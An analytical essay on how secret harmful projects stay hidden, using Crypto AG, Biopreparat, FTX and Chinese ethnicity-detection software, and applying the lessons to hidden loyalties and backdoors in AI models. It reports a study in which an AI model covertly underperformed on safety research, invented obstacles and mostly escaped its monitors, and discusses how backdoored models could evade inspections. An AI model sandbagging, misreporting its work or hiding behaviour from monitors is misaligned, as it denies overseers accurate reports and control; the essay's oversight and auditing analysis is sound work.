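A large secret project is risky for its organizers because every person who understands it could refuse to take part or report it. Suppose each recruit independently has a 10% chance of doing so. With three recruits, the chance that all of them go along is 0.9³, or about 73%. With 20 it falls to about 12%, and with 50 to about 0.5%.

The real numbers are unknown, and assuming that people act independently makes large conspiracies look harder than they are. Organizers choose people they trust, as Bankman-Fried did, and people are less likely to object when they see their colleagues go along. At Volkswagen, 15 engineers attended one meeting about a defeat device, and the company still kept the secret for years. But the calculation does show why organizers prefer a small group, and it fits FTX, where the inner circle kept its secret for three and a half years,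 until customers tried to withdraw their money.

Compartmentalization is one way to keep the inner circle small, because people who do not understand a project have no reason to report it. But someone has to design the whole system and check that it works, and capable engineers tend to ask what their work is for.

AI could reduce the number much further. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work rather than write the code. As long as engineers review the changes, they can still notice a suspicious one. The danger grows if companies also have AI do the reviewing because people cannot keep up with the volume.

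Altering a model's training might once have required a data team, several engineers and a group of testers. If AI agents can do all of this work, an executive and one technical lead could make the change without telling any of these people. The company might not even have to exclude these potential witnesses deliberately, because it would already have moved them to other work or stopped hiring for their jobs as it became more efficient.

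### Would AI workers go along?

AI agents might also refuse. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a request to build a secret loyalty into a model would be clearly harmful.

There is some evidence that a model's ethical doubts can affect its work even when it does not refuse. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model similar coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was described as safety research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The lower completion rate on safety research was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially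 no gap.

AI agents that quietly did bad work could be a serious problem for an inner circle. The loyalty they built might fail or be easy to detect, and the organizers might not learn this until too late. But the finding is weak protection. The model still completed a good part of the work, and a patient organizer could repeat the failed tasks. The tasks were also legitimate research, so the experiment does not show what the model would do if an executive asked it to help secretly take control of a product. An organizer with enough access could train the reluctance out of the agents or use a version that never had it.

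A model's silent reluctance is also much less useful than a human colleague's objection. An engineer who refuses can warn the board, a regulator or a journalist. GPT-6 Astra told nobody, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. It would therefore be better if models refused openly and their refusals went into records that executives cannot delete.

Another reason for doubt is that models may not yet be capable enough. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but expected that models might soon acquire these abilities. Their judgment predates the models of late 2026 and may already be out of date. OpenAI's finding gives some reason to think so, because a model that can hide poor work from its monitors already has some of the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would require.

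A secret loyalty does not have to be sophisticated to cause great harm. Alameda's privilege was a short list of exceptions in the code, and it helped Bankman-Fried take billions of dollars. Hidden priority for one person's instructions in an AI model could be just as simple. It would be most dangerous in a widely trusted system that few people could inspect.

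## Crypto AG and Biopreparat: secret programs run by states

Dozens of governments trusted the Swiss company Crypto AG to protect their diplomatic and military messages. From 1970, US and West German intelligence services secretly owned the company and made sure they could read many of those messages. Most of the people who designed, sold and repaired its cipher machines did not know this. In the same decade, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program inside a civilian organization called Biopreparat. It is hard to keep weapons scientists from knowing what they are making, so Biopreparat told many of them part or all of the truth and made it very difficult for them to tell anyone else.

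### Who owned Crypto AG

The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. He already had an informal understanding with American codebreakers that he would sell his strongest machines only to countries they approved of, and in 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing and paid him for lost sales. When Hagelin wanted to retire, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs. They signed their agreement in June 1970.

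The German broadcaster ZDF, The Washington Post and Swiss television jointly disclosed the purchase in February 2020, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The journalists had obtained internal CIA and BND histories of the operation, so much of what follows comes from intelligence officers describing one of their own successes. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose writers advised the journalists, gives the most detailed technical account. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss parliament's oversight committee for the intelligence services (GPDel) accepted the CIA history as authentic but found it often imprecise about Switzerland and sometimes wrong.

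The new owners hid behind several layers of companies. Each party could see only the next layer, and some heard a false story.

| Party | Whom it took to be behind Crypto AG |
|---|---|
| Customers and the public | A holding company in Liechtenstein |
| The law firm that administered the holding company | A German trust company |
| The German trust company | The agency that managed the West German government's property |
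| The head of Motorola, an American company that developed some of the machines | The German engineering company Siemens, using designs from US intelligence |

Siemens had considered buying half of the company but withdrew. It agreed to pose as the owner if anyone ever asked.

### How weakened designs reached customers

An electronic cipher machine produces a stream of seemingly random ones and zeros and uses it to scramble a message. If an eavesdropper can't predict the stream, the message stays secret. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the US codebreaking agency NSA, worked out how to design a stream that looked random but that the NSA could still break with enough computing power.

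A journalist later suggested that Crypto AG's machines sent the secret key along with each message. Crypto Museum knows of only one device that worked this way, a voice encryptor. In the others, the weakness was part of the mathematics, so an inspector would have found no suspicious component.

The designs reached Crypto AG as outside advice. The NSA passed its algorithms to a cover company called Intercom Associates, which gave them to Motorola or advised Crypto AG directly. West Germany's cipher authority worked through an advisory board that Siemens provided. An engineer in Switzerland would have seen well-qualified consultants recommending a design, which is normal in a technical business.

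Crypto AG made secure versions of its machines for approved countries, including Switzerland and Sweden, and "readable" ones for the rest. In 1963, the NSA and CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that customers would have different ideas of how to use the machines safely.

By 1977, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. American officials estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less.

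The chief executive and a few others knew who the owners were. As early as August 1970, NSA visitors noticed that the company's engineers improved the machines for almost any customer who asked. This was a problem for the small group, because staff who did not know about the weaknesses kept repairing them.

### The engineers who noticed

Several engineers and mathematicians each designed a strong algorithm, and then management told them to replace it with one from an outside party. In most cases they could see that the replacement was weaker.

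Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed weak algorithms when customers complained. In 1974, he repaired a machine after Austria and Yugoslavia found a flaw in it. In late 1976, the NSA discovered that he had also strengthened a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, and that the agency could no longer read the army's messages. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, dismissed him in March 1977. The NSA and CIA opposed the dismissal because they feared what an angry former employee might do, and the NSA secretly tried to find him another job.

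Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had in fact known about the operation, had worked with the CIA and NSA, and had resigned because his conscience troubled him. There is good evidence that he knew. Minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola list him alongside American intelligence officers working under cover. In 1977, according to GPDel, the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. It is less clear whether Frutiger resigned or Wagner dismissed him.

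Jürg Spörndli seems to have worked out from the machines themselves that they were rigged. In 1978 (the more plausible of two dates Crypto Museum gives), Egypt complained about the security of a teleprinter encryption device. The NSA prepared a fix that made the device harder to break but left its messages readable to the agency. Spörndli had meanwhile written a fix that made it completely secure. After an internal crisis, the company sent Egypt the NSA's version.

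In February 1979, Spörndli found that anyone who knew just 100 characters of a message's original text could break the encryption of the company's most important product line. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines. An NSA mathematician designed a replacement algorithm that withstood this attack but that the NSA could still break with more effort. Spörndli's honest report had shown the owners which weakness customers were likely to find next. The Argentine navy found it four months later, and Wagner was able to offer the new version at once.

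Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired in 1978, soon broke the revised algorithm too. She also developed a data encryptor whose messages the NSA could not read. The NSA quickly designed a chip to weaken it, but the company had already produced 50 secure units. The owners let the company sell these because the buyers were banks, and the owners did not want to spy on banks.

### A mathematician who knew

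After Frutiger left, the owners decided that the next head of research had to know the secret. They chose a man from Siemens, who could not cope with angry customers and suspicious colleagues while hiding what he knew. He began to drink heavily and lost his job after a traffic accident. His successor, also from Siemens, did little better.

They had more success with Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom they recruited with the help of Swedish intelligence. He became a scientific adviser reporting directly to the chief executive, rather than head of the department, and for about 15 years he replaced his colleagues' secure algorithms with readable ones. The hardest part of his job was explaining to them why this was necessary. But the engineers respected him, and he could give technical reasons where earlier managers had given orders.

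Widman also persuaded customers by admitting some faults. He told them that the company's old algorithms, developed before he arrived, were weak and that he would fix them. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina learned that its enemies had been reading its messages and summoned him to Buenos Aires. He said that they had broken only an old type of voice scrambler and that the company's digital machines were safe. He was bluffing, and Argentina continued to buy from Crypto AG.

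Crypto AG's treatment of its engineers is better evidence of intent than the weaknesses in its ciphers. Any manufacturer can sell a flawed cipher by mistake, but it is much harder to find an innocent reason for repeatedly rejecting better designs from its own staff for some customers and not others.

### The salesman who went to prison

Hans Bühler was one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, but he did not know who owned the company. In March 1992 he flew to Tehran on a routine trip, where Iran arrested him and held him for nine months.

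Iran's reason for choosing him is uncertain. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, reports that the Iranians had begun to suspect the machines. Crypto Museum reports that the official grounds included spying and bribery but that Iran never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA concluded that Iran probably wanted to exchange him for an Iranian whom Switzerland had recently arrested.

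The BND secretly paid Bühler's $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA contribute half. Crypto AG dismissed him two months after his return, again against its owners' wishes. He publicly accused the company of selling rigged machines and contacted Frutiger and nearly everyone else who worked there. The affair helped persuade the BND to leave the operation, and the CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

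Dobson and colleagues ask what duty of care the two agencies owed employees who were unknowingly putting themselves at risk. Compartmentalization protected the secret partly by putting such people at risk. Because Bühler did not know about the operation, he could not reveal it under questioning, but he also had no chance to decide whether the job was worth the danger.

### Why the police could not prove it

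The Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG twice. After the former head of research came to them in 1977, they asked the army's communications office for help, and in 1979 it advised obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. The office did not get one until 1982. A year later, it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though it noticed that the machine's circuits did not match the user documentation.

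In 1994, after Bühler's accusations, the police questioned him again along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two people could describe any manipulation, and the others had only heard rumors. The police also failed to identify the owners, because they could trace ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with some German capital. The GPDel found no sign that politicians had interfered and judged that the police had done their work properly.

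Nearly everyone at the company could honestly tell investigators that they had seen nothing wrong. When most staff do not know the purpose of their work, nineteen interviews that reveal nothing are weak evidence of innocence. The two people who could describe manipulation deserved more weight than two witnesses normally would.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no indication of this. According to GPDel, the service wanted to break the weakened machines itself and stay on good terms with the Americans, but it had no right to put those interests ahead of a criminal investigation. The service later received technical details with American consent, which in GPDel's view made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did.

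Within the Swiss service, only its head and one or two others knew. In 2017, the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note about the matter. No defense minister heard of it until 2019. The GPDel asked for briefings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but nobody mentioned Crypto AG.

The committee nonetheless considered the cooperation lawful, because Swiss law lets the country's intelligence service use a Swiss company together with a foreign service to spy abroad. Without that cooperation, such a company might be committing a crime.

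The GPDel learned that a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to Switzerland's own federal government. Swiss television identified the company as Omnisec, whose customers also included the bank UBS, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

### Biopreparat's civilian cover

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It was also one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official records. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, which belonged on paper to the civilian microbiology industry.

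The fullest insider account is *Biohazard* (1999), a memoir by Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's second-in-command when he left in 1992. The arms-control researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed other former scientists for their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Russia has kept most of the relevant archives closed, so both books rely heavily on memory. Alibek later worked in American biodefense, and other specialists have disputed some of his technical claims. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, so its existence is not in doubt.

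Biopreparat's cover was effective because much of it was true. The organization developed and made vaccines and other medical products, which gave it a reason to employ microbiologists, build laboratories and buy foreign equipment. Military officers ran it but worked as civilians. According to Alibek, it had more than 30,000 staff at its height. Many of them did ordinary civilian work and could describe their jobs honestly to outsiders.

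### Layers of explanation

Biopreparat used compartmentalization differently from Crypto AG. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, it had a series of cover stories, which it called legends. The outermost legend described civilian biotechnology. People with some security clearance learned that the institutes also did secret work, but were told its purpose was to defend the country against biological attack. Only those with higher clearance learned that the purpose was to make weapons.

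The middle story, that the work was defensive, probably did the most to keep the program going. It gave employees an explanation for the guards, the secrecy and the military interest, and much of the laboratory work would have looked similar in a defensive program. At Crypto AG, engineers who noticed something odd received no such explanation, and several began looking for one.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that compartmentalization slowed the Soviet program because scientists could not easily learn from one another's work. Dividing knowledge to prevent leaks also makes it harder for an organization's own people to find mistakes.

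### Recruitment, privileges and justifications

Recruiters approached promising young scientists and doctors and told them little about the work until they had accepted. Alibek was finishing his training as a military doctor in 1975 when an official offered him a post. He recalls that a security officer later told him about the treaty and said that the United States had signed it too but was lying about having stopped.

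This was a neutralization that the employer supplied at the start. The employer presented the work as a defense against an enemy who was already cheating, so a recruit could break the treaty and still feel loyal and decent. Soviet scientists had no practical way to check this claim, because they could rarely travel and the security services decided what they learned about American programs.

The rewards were substantial by Soviet standards and included better pay, housing, foreign scientific journals and modern equipment. The physicist Vladimir Pasechnik was offered his own institute in Leningrad, with a generous budget. Open research in the Soviet Union could seldom offer an ambitious scientist as much.

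Leaving Biopreparat was difficult. The KGB had officers in the institutes, and a scientist who had spent ten years on secret work had few publications to show another employer. Anyone who voiced doubts about the work would have risked losing their career and home, and possibly going to prison. Crypto AG's engineers, by contrast, could resign and talk to a newspaper. This difference probably explains why suspicions about Crypto AG appeared repeatedly in the press from the early 1990s, while Biopreparat's secret came out mainly through people who left the country.

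### The defectors

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In 1979, a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible, and the question stayed open until the 1990s. Satellite photographs showed large, well-guarded buildings but not what people did inside them.

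In October 1989, Pasechnik contacted the British authorities while on a business trip to Paris and did not go home. As the director of an institute, he could tell them that Biopreparat's civilian work hid a weapons program, and how large the program was. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to endanger his reforms by making it public. Soviet officials denied that the program existed but agreed to let foreign experts visit some sites.

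Alibek followed in 1992. He dates the end of his belief in the program to December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation on a return visit to the United States. At former weapons sites, he saw old, abandoned buildings and concluded that the Americans really had given up their program. If his account is right, seeing the sites once was enough to make him abandon a justification he had relied on for 16 years.

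### How the hosts managed the visits

A joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Alibek helped organize the Soviet side and describes the preparations in his memoir. Staff removed or hid incriminating equipment, cleaned the laboratories and rehearsed a civilian or defensive explanation for whatever remained. The hosts filled the schedule with long journeys, speeches and meals to leave less time for inspection.

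The preparations only partly worked. The visitors saw buildings and equipment that seemed far too large for the research their hosts described. In one dark room, where the lights supposedly did not work, the escorts objected when the British expert Christopher Davis took out a flashlight. At another institute, a staff member truthfully answered a question from Davis's colleague David Kelly, contradicting senior officials. The team left convinced that there was an offensive program, but it had no conclusive proof, so the Soviet government could still deny it.

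The hosts had controlled the choice of sites, the timing and most of the conversations. They had much less control over junior employees who had not learned the official answer, and they could not change the size of the buildings. Pasechnik's evidence also mattered, because the team knew what to ask about before arriving.

In April 1992, Yeltsin ordered the offensive work to stop. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on further visits, and foreign experts saw several more civilian sites over the next two years. The agreement also provided for visits to military sites, but the three governments could not settle the terms and the process broke down. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to these inspectors. The civilian institutes were only part of the program, so even a perfect inspection of them could not have shown that the whole program had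 ended.

### Designs that arrive from outside an AI developer

A state that wanted a hidden function in a widely used AI model could follow either example. It could supply the harmful part from outside without telling the developer's staff, or recruit a closed group and tell its members what they were building.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a coding assistant to foreign governments. A consultancy linked to the developer's own government supplies a set of training examples, supposedly to improve the model's work on old software. An engineer notices that, for some customers, the assistant now leaves the same security flaw in much of the code it writes. The engineer retrains the model without the examples, and the flaw disappears. A week later, a senior adviser restores the flawed version and says only that the matter is closed.

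No single event in this story proves wrongdoing. AI developers regularly buy data and take advice, and a manager may reject a fix because it slows the model or breaks something else. Governments can also have protective reasons that they cannot explain. In the 1970s, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in parts of the US Data Encryption Standard whose design nobody would explain. About 15 years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful attack and found that the standard's designers had built these parts to resist it. But the NSA had also favored a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break.

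Crypto AG's staff repeatedly found weaknesses and wrote working repairs, then saw them replaced by weaker versions from outsiders. The weaker versions went to the customers the company's owners wanted to spy on. An auditor of an AI developer could look for the same warning sign by tracing where training data and model components came from and by reading the history of rejected security fixes. The auditor should also ask the engineers who wrote the fixes what reason they were given for the rejection. If the reason is secret, someone independent with the necessary clearance needs to check it, because otherwise citing national security would be enough to end any inquiry.

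### Sealed groups in AI companies

A closed group inside an AI developer would be harder to recognize because AI companies ordinarily keep some work secret, and governments have legitimate reasons to classify some AI work. The group's claim that its work was defensive would also be easy to believe, because researchers who study cyberattacks to prevent them need many of the same skills and tools as people who carry them out.

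Biopreparat's scientists accepted a claim about a foreign rival that they could not test. Employees of a classified AI project could be in a similar position if managers told them that another country was already building the same thing. The claim might be true, but it would be safer if some people outside the project could see the evidence and stop the work if the evidence was poor.

Members of a closed group may find it hard to leave if they depend on it for unusually high pay and cannot describe their work to another employer. If they also have nobody outside the group they can lawfully complain to, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Each of these conditions can exist in a legitimate project, and a government can ease the last one without giving up secrecy by appointing an independent official with clearance to hear concerns.

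### Inspections and what differs for AI

A managed inspection of an AI developer could look much like the visits of 1991. The developer might ask for several weeks' notice and choose which office the inspectors visit, which staff they meet and which version of the model they test. The inspectors could test that version thoroughly and still learn nothing about a different version that a government customer uses. They would learn more if they could choose sites at short notice, speak to junior staff without managers present and follow up information from former employees.

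However, site visits would probably reveal less about AI than they did about biology. Biopreparat's buildings and equipment gave visitors reason to doubt the civilian explanation. An AI project needs no special facilities beyond computing, and a data center looks the same whether or not the model inside it is harmful. Outsiders may be able to detect the training of a large model from scratch because it uses so much electricity and so many chips, but adding a hidden behavior to an existing model can take far less of both.

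Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, can also be copied. Biopreparat had to move or disguise heavy equipment before its visitors came, but a developer could keep a modified model at another site and show inspectors a clean one without removing anything from the building they visited. Inspectors can reduce this risk by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights they test and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use. The comparison shows whether the two are identical, but not whether the tested model is safe or whether the developer has undeclared copies.

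Copying a model could also help a whistleblower. Pasechnik brought British intelligence his knowledge and reputation, but he could not let them inspect his institute. An employee who left a secret AI project might be able to bring the model itself for outsiders to test. Developers have strong reasons to prevent such copying, because thieves and foreign governments also want the weights. If an outside body could securely examine a model at an employee's request, it would get some of the same evidence without anyone having to steal the model.

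Crypto AG's customers, like Volkswagen's, owned their machines, and several found weaknesses by studying the equipment. Governments that buy an AI model for sensitive work could get similar access by asking for the weights and running the model on their own computers. However, AuditBench suggests that even auditors with good tools would often miss a hidden behavior.

A state that orders a secret weakness may also lose control of it. Several other European intelligence services learned to read messages encrypted on Crypto AG's machines, and Britain did so during the Falklands War with Dutch help after the NSA refused. A state could similarly lose control of a backdoor in an AI model if a rival stole or guessed the condition that activates it. The backdoor might also pass to a company that knew nothing about it, because developers often build new models from old ones.

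The Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde was in something like this position. He took over Crypto AG's products in 2018 and may not have known about the CIA's role. After a government meeting about the affair on 20 December 2019, the Swiss economics ministry suspended his new company's general export licenses, apparently to avoid bad press. The GPDel later judged that the suspension was legally unjustified. According to Swiss press reports cited by Crypto Museum, in July 2020 the company was about to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

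## The state as customer: ethnicity-recognition software and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The CIA and BND got a harmful system from Crypto AG by secretly owning the company, but a government can also describe the function it wants in a tender and buy from whoever offers it. Chinese police forces did this with software that uses faces to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. A government can also use its buying power against a supplier that sets conditions. In March 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) excluded the AI developer Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on the military use of its model, Claude.

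### Harm that governments and firms produce together

The criminologists Ronald Kramer and Raymond Michalowski introduced the term "state-corporate crime" in 1990 for harm that results from the relationship between a government and a company. The government may direct the harm, quietly approve of it, or merely fail to restrain the company. For example, several agencies had let managers keep breaking safety rules at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, before a fire there killed 25 workers in 1991. Police who order software that recognizes an ethnic group play a much more active role than those agencies did.

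Early definitions of the term covered all socially injurious acts, including lawful ones. Critics reply that a government's act is not a crime merely because someone disapproves of it. This disagreement matters here because software that recognizes Uyghurs is legal in China but can still be a deliberately harmful AI system, depending on what its makers knew and intended.

The broadest evidence on such partnerships concerns atrocity crimes, such as genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. *Doing Business in Zones of Legal Risk* (Karstedt, Huisman, van Baar and colleagues, 2026) examines 205 cases of corporate involvement since World War II, from 36 countries. Three of the researchers had earlier published an overview of 105 cases, *The Involvement of Corporations in Atrocity Crimes* (2022). The 2026 study starts from a framework by the International Commission of Jurists, which calls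 places where grave abuses are widespread "zones of legal risk". A company can become complicit there by selling products that others use in the crimes, or by buying products made through those crimes.

State bodies were complicit in most cases, and nonstate actors were involved in about a quarter, according to Simpson and van Rooij. Karstedt and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups cases with similar combinations of features, to identify six "risk profiles". The profiles differ by industry, the company's partners in the crime, how the company was involved, and what it contributed. They are meant to help regulators decide what to check. For instance, regulators should examine what customers order from a camera maker that sells to police, and who supplies a firm that buys minerals from a war zone.

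Like the earlier studies of scandals and saboteurs, this one covers only participants, so it is more useful for understanding how firms become involved than how often they do. Karstedt and colleagues found that these crimes were easier where guardians were absent or protected only some people. In Xinjiang, the customer was the police, who would ordinarily be among the guardians.

### Software that recognizes Uyghurs

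Developers have to build ethnicity detection, which sorts strangers into groups, separately from face recognition, which identifies individuals. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that a developer needs thousands of hand-selected pictures of Uyghur faces, which probably means thousands of hours of labor. A camera system is very unlikely to start reporting Uyghurs unless somebody has labeled Uyghurs for it, whereas a language model may learn to recognize a test without anyone wanting it to.

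Healy works for IPVM, an American research group that investigates surveillance technology and found most of the documents in this case. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes the best known of them, a test report from January 2018. Huawei, China's largest technology company, had tested face-recognition software from the Chinese firm Megvii on Huawei servers, network equipment and cameras. The software passed a test for a "Uyghur alert", one of dozens of "basic functions" that the testers checked. Huawei had marked the report confidential but left it on its European website, where IPVM found it through a Google search. Huawei deleted it soon after IPVM asked for comment.

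Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application and that the company supplied only general-purpose products. It later said it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's findings "purely slander".

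Huawei may well have written none of the recognition software, and the test report does not mention any place where police used it. But the company's testers checked that the alarm worked, so some of its staff knew about the function. Healy also found that Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had applied in July 2018 for a patent on a system that would classify passersby as Uyghur or Han, China's majority group. The application does not show that Huawei built the system, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it does not develop such systems. Megvii's denial is even less convincing, because its software had passed a test of a function with "Uyghur" in the name.

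Other companies left similar evidence on their own websites. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised a camera that identified Uyghurs. A guide from Alibaba's cloud division listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the things its software could detect, apparently for censoring images and videos online. Dahua, Hikvision's main rival, denied selling an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". But Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports that IPVM and the Los Angeles Times then found company documents about "real-time Uyghur Warnings".

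Whether the makers knowingly accepted the harm depends partly on when they acted. Activists and UN experts say China has detained at least a million Muslims in camps in Xinjiang. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training and denies any abuse. In January 2018 the outside world knew little about the camps, and a tester at Huawei may not have known much more. By October 2019 the US government had sanctioned Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua over their alleged part in the repression. A company that kept selling the function after that could hardly claim not to know how police might use it.

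### From police standard to product feature

The alarm could end up on a test checklist even if nobody at these companies had an opinion about Uyghurs. In 2017, IPVM found a draft standard for face recognition from China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. The draft listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" as a function systems should have. The ministry never published the draft, but a similar standard that came out the same year, GA/T 1400.3, called for detecting "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group.

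Officially, these functions were only recommended. But Healy quotes a supplier of the standards who advised customers to treat "recommended" as mandatory, and local authorities wrote the functions into their tenders. Yulin, a city in southern China, required a system that could tell Uyghur from Han faces. Suqian, near the east coast, and authorities in the northwestern province of Gansu made similar requests. None of these places is in Xinjiang. Asher-Schapiro reports in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that in November 2020 even a small housing project in Beijing required cameras that met a standard for sorting people by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle.

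When a state writes a political aim into a tender, it gives companies a commercial reason to serve that aim. A company that leaves out the required function loses the contract to one that includes it, so the sales department asks for the function, managers put it on the development plan, and testers add it to their checklist. Each person can regard the work as meeting a customer's specification. The pressure to comply is also a form of strain, because a company that refuses gives up sales that its competitors will take.

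Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that Hikvision, Dahua and a third camera maker, Uniview, helped write GA/T 1400.3 themselves. Dahua told Asher-Schapiro that it had no part in the section that mentions ethnic groups. That may be true, since different organizations can draft different parts of a standard. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* first credited Uniview with six police standards that called for tracking ethnicity or skin color, but IPVM later corrected the number to two.

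This cooperation makes it hard to tell whether the police demanded the function or the industry offered it. A supplier that can already detect ethnicity gains an advantage when a standard includes that function. Van Wingerde and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where polluting companies and their regulators had designed rules together.

Hikvision and Dahua both built Uyghur detection despite their different owners, so ownership seems to have mattered less than one might expect. A state-owned defense electronics group controls Hikvision, while Dahua's founder and his wife control that company, and state enterprises hold only 13.3% of its shares. Dahua had nearly $1 billion in Xinjiang contracts, more than any other supplier on record, so ordinary purchasing was enough to enlist a private firm.

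A Hikvision spokesman told Asher-Schapiro that the company, as a manufacturer, "does not oversee the operation of our products". A maker with no say in how customers use its cameras can more easily feel that it isn't responsible for the consequences. This justification fits Hikvision badly, because several of its Xinjiang contracts required it to build, finance and run the surveillance systems for years, including one in Pishan County that was due to last until 2040.

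It is uncertain how well the software worked. IPVM reported that a dozen Chinese police departments were using Uyghur detection, but expected it to make many mistakes because it relies on subtle facial differences in poor video. Experts told Asher-Schapiro that it was unclear how far the national systems were operating, and one noted that police databases often had blank fields for race and skin color. Even inaccurate software would do harm, because it would lead police to pursue people it misidentified as well as Uyghurs who had done nothing.

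### What happened after the companies' denials

Hikvision told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had phased out minority recognition. IPVM objected that the company had offered no proof and that Chinese police tenders still required the function. In December 2022, Chengmai County in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract for surveillance equipment. The contract document listed a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of its "Standard Configuration", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). An official could have copied an old specification, but Hikvision's statement alone does not show that it had removed the function.

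In December 2024, Hikvision and Dahua each canceled contracts in Xinjiang. Dahua gave no reason, but Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* suggests that Dahua wanted to protect its sales abroad, where sanctions and criticism had hurt both companies. Foreign customers may therefore have had some success as guardians, though ending a contract in Xinjiang does not remove ethnicity recognition from any cameras sold elsewhere in China.

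Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much thinner. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it had banned a user probably connected to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool to warn of travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records instead of analyzing faces. The proposal suggests that some officials still wanted software of this kind, though it does not show that anyone built the tool.

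The shortage of recent documents about face recognition is weak evidence that companies have stopped offering ethnicity detection. Huawei, Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview all deleted material after investigators found it, and companies caught this way have good reason to keep such material off their websites.

An older document, Megvii's prospectus for a planned stock-market listing, also shows how a company can exaggerate its safeguards. The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of Megvii's AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had declined the invitation and never joined, which a call to each listed member would have revealed.

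### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic also began with contract language. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term within three days. These details come from a federal appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

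Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled out mass surveillance.

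The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company. The department asked Anthropic to remove two restrictions, not to build a weapon or a surveillance tool, and wanting freedom of action is not evidence of a plan to spy on Americans. The dispute is therefore not a case of a deliberately harmful AI system, but it shows the risk a developer takes when it refuses a powerful customer.

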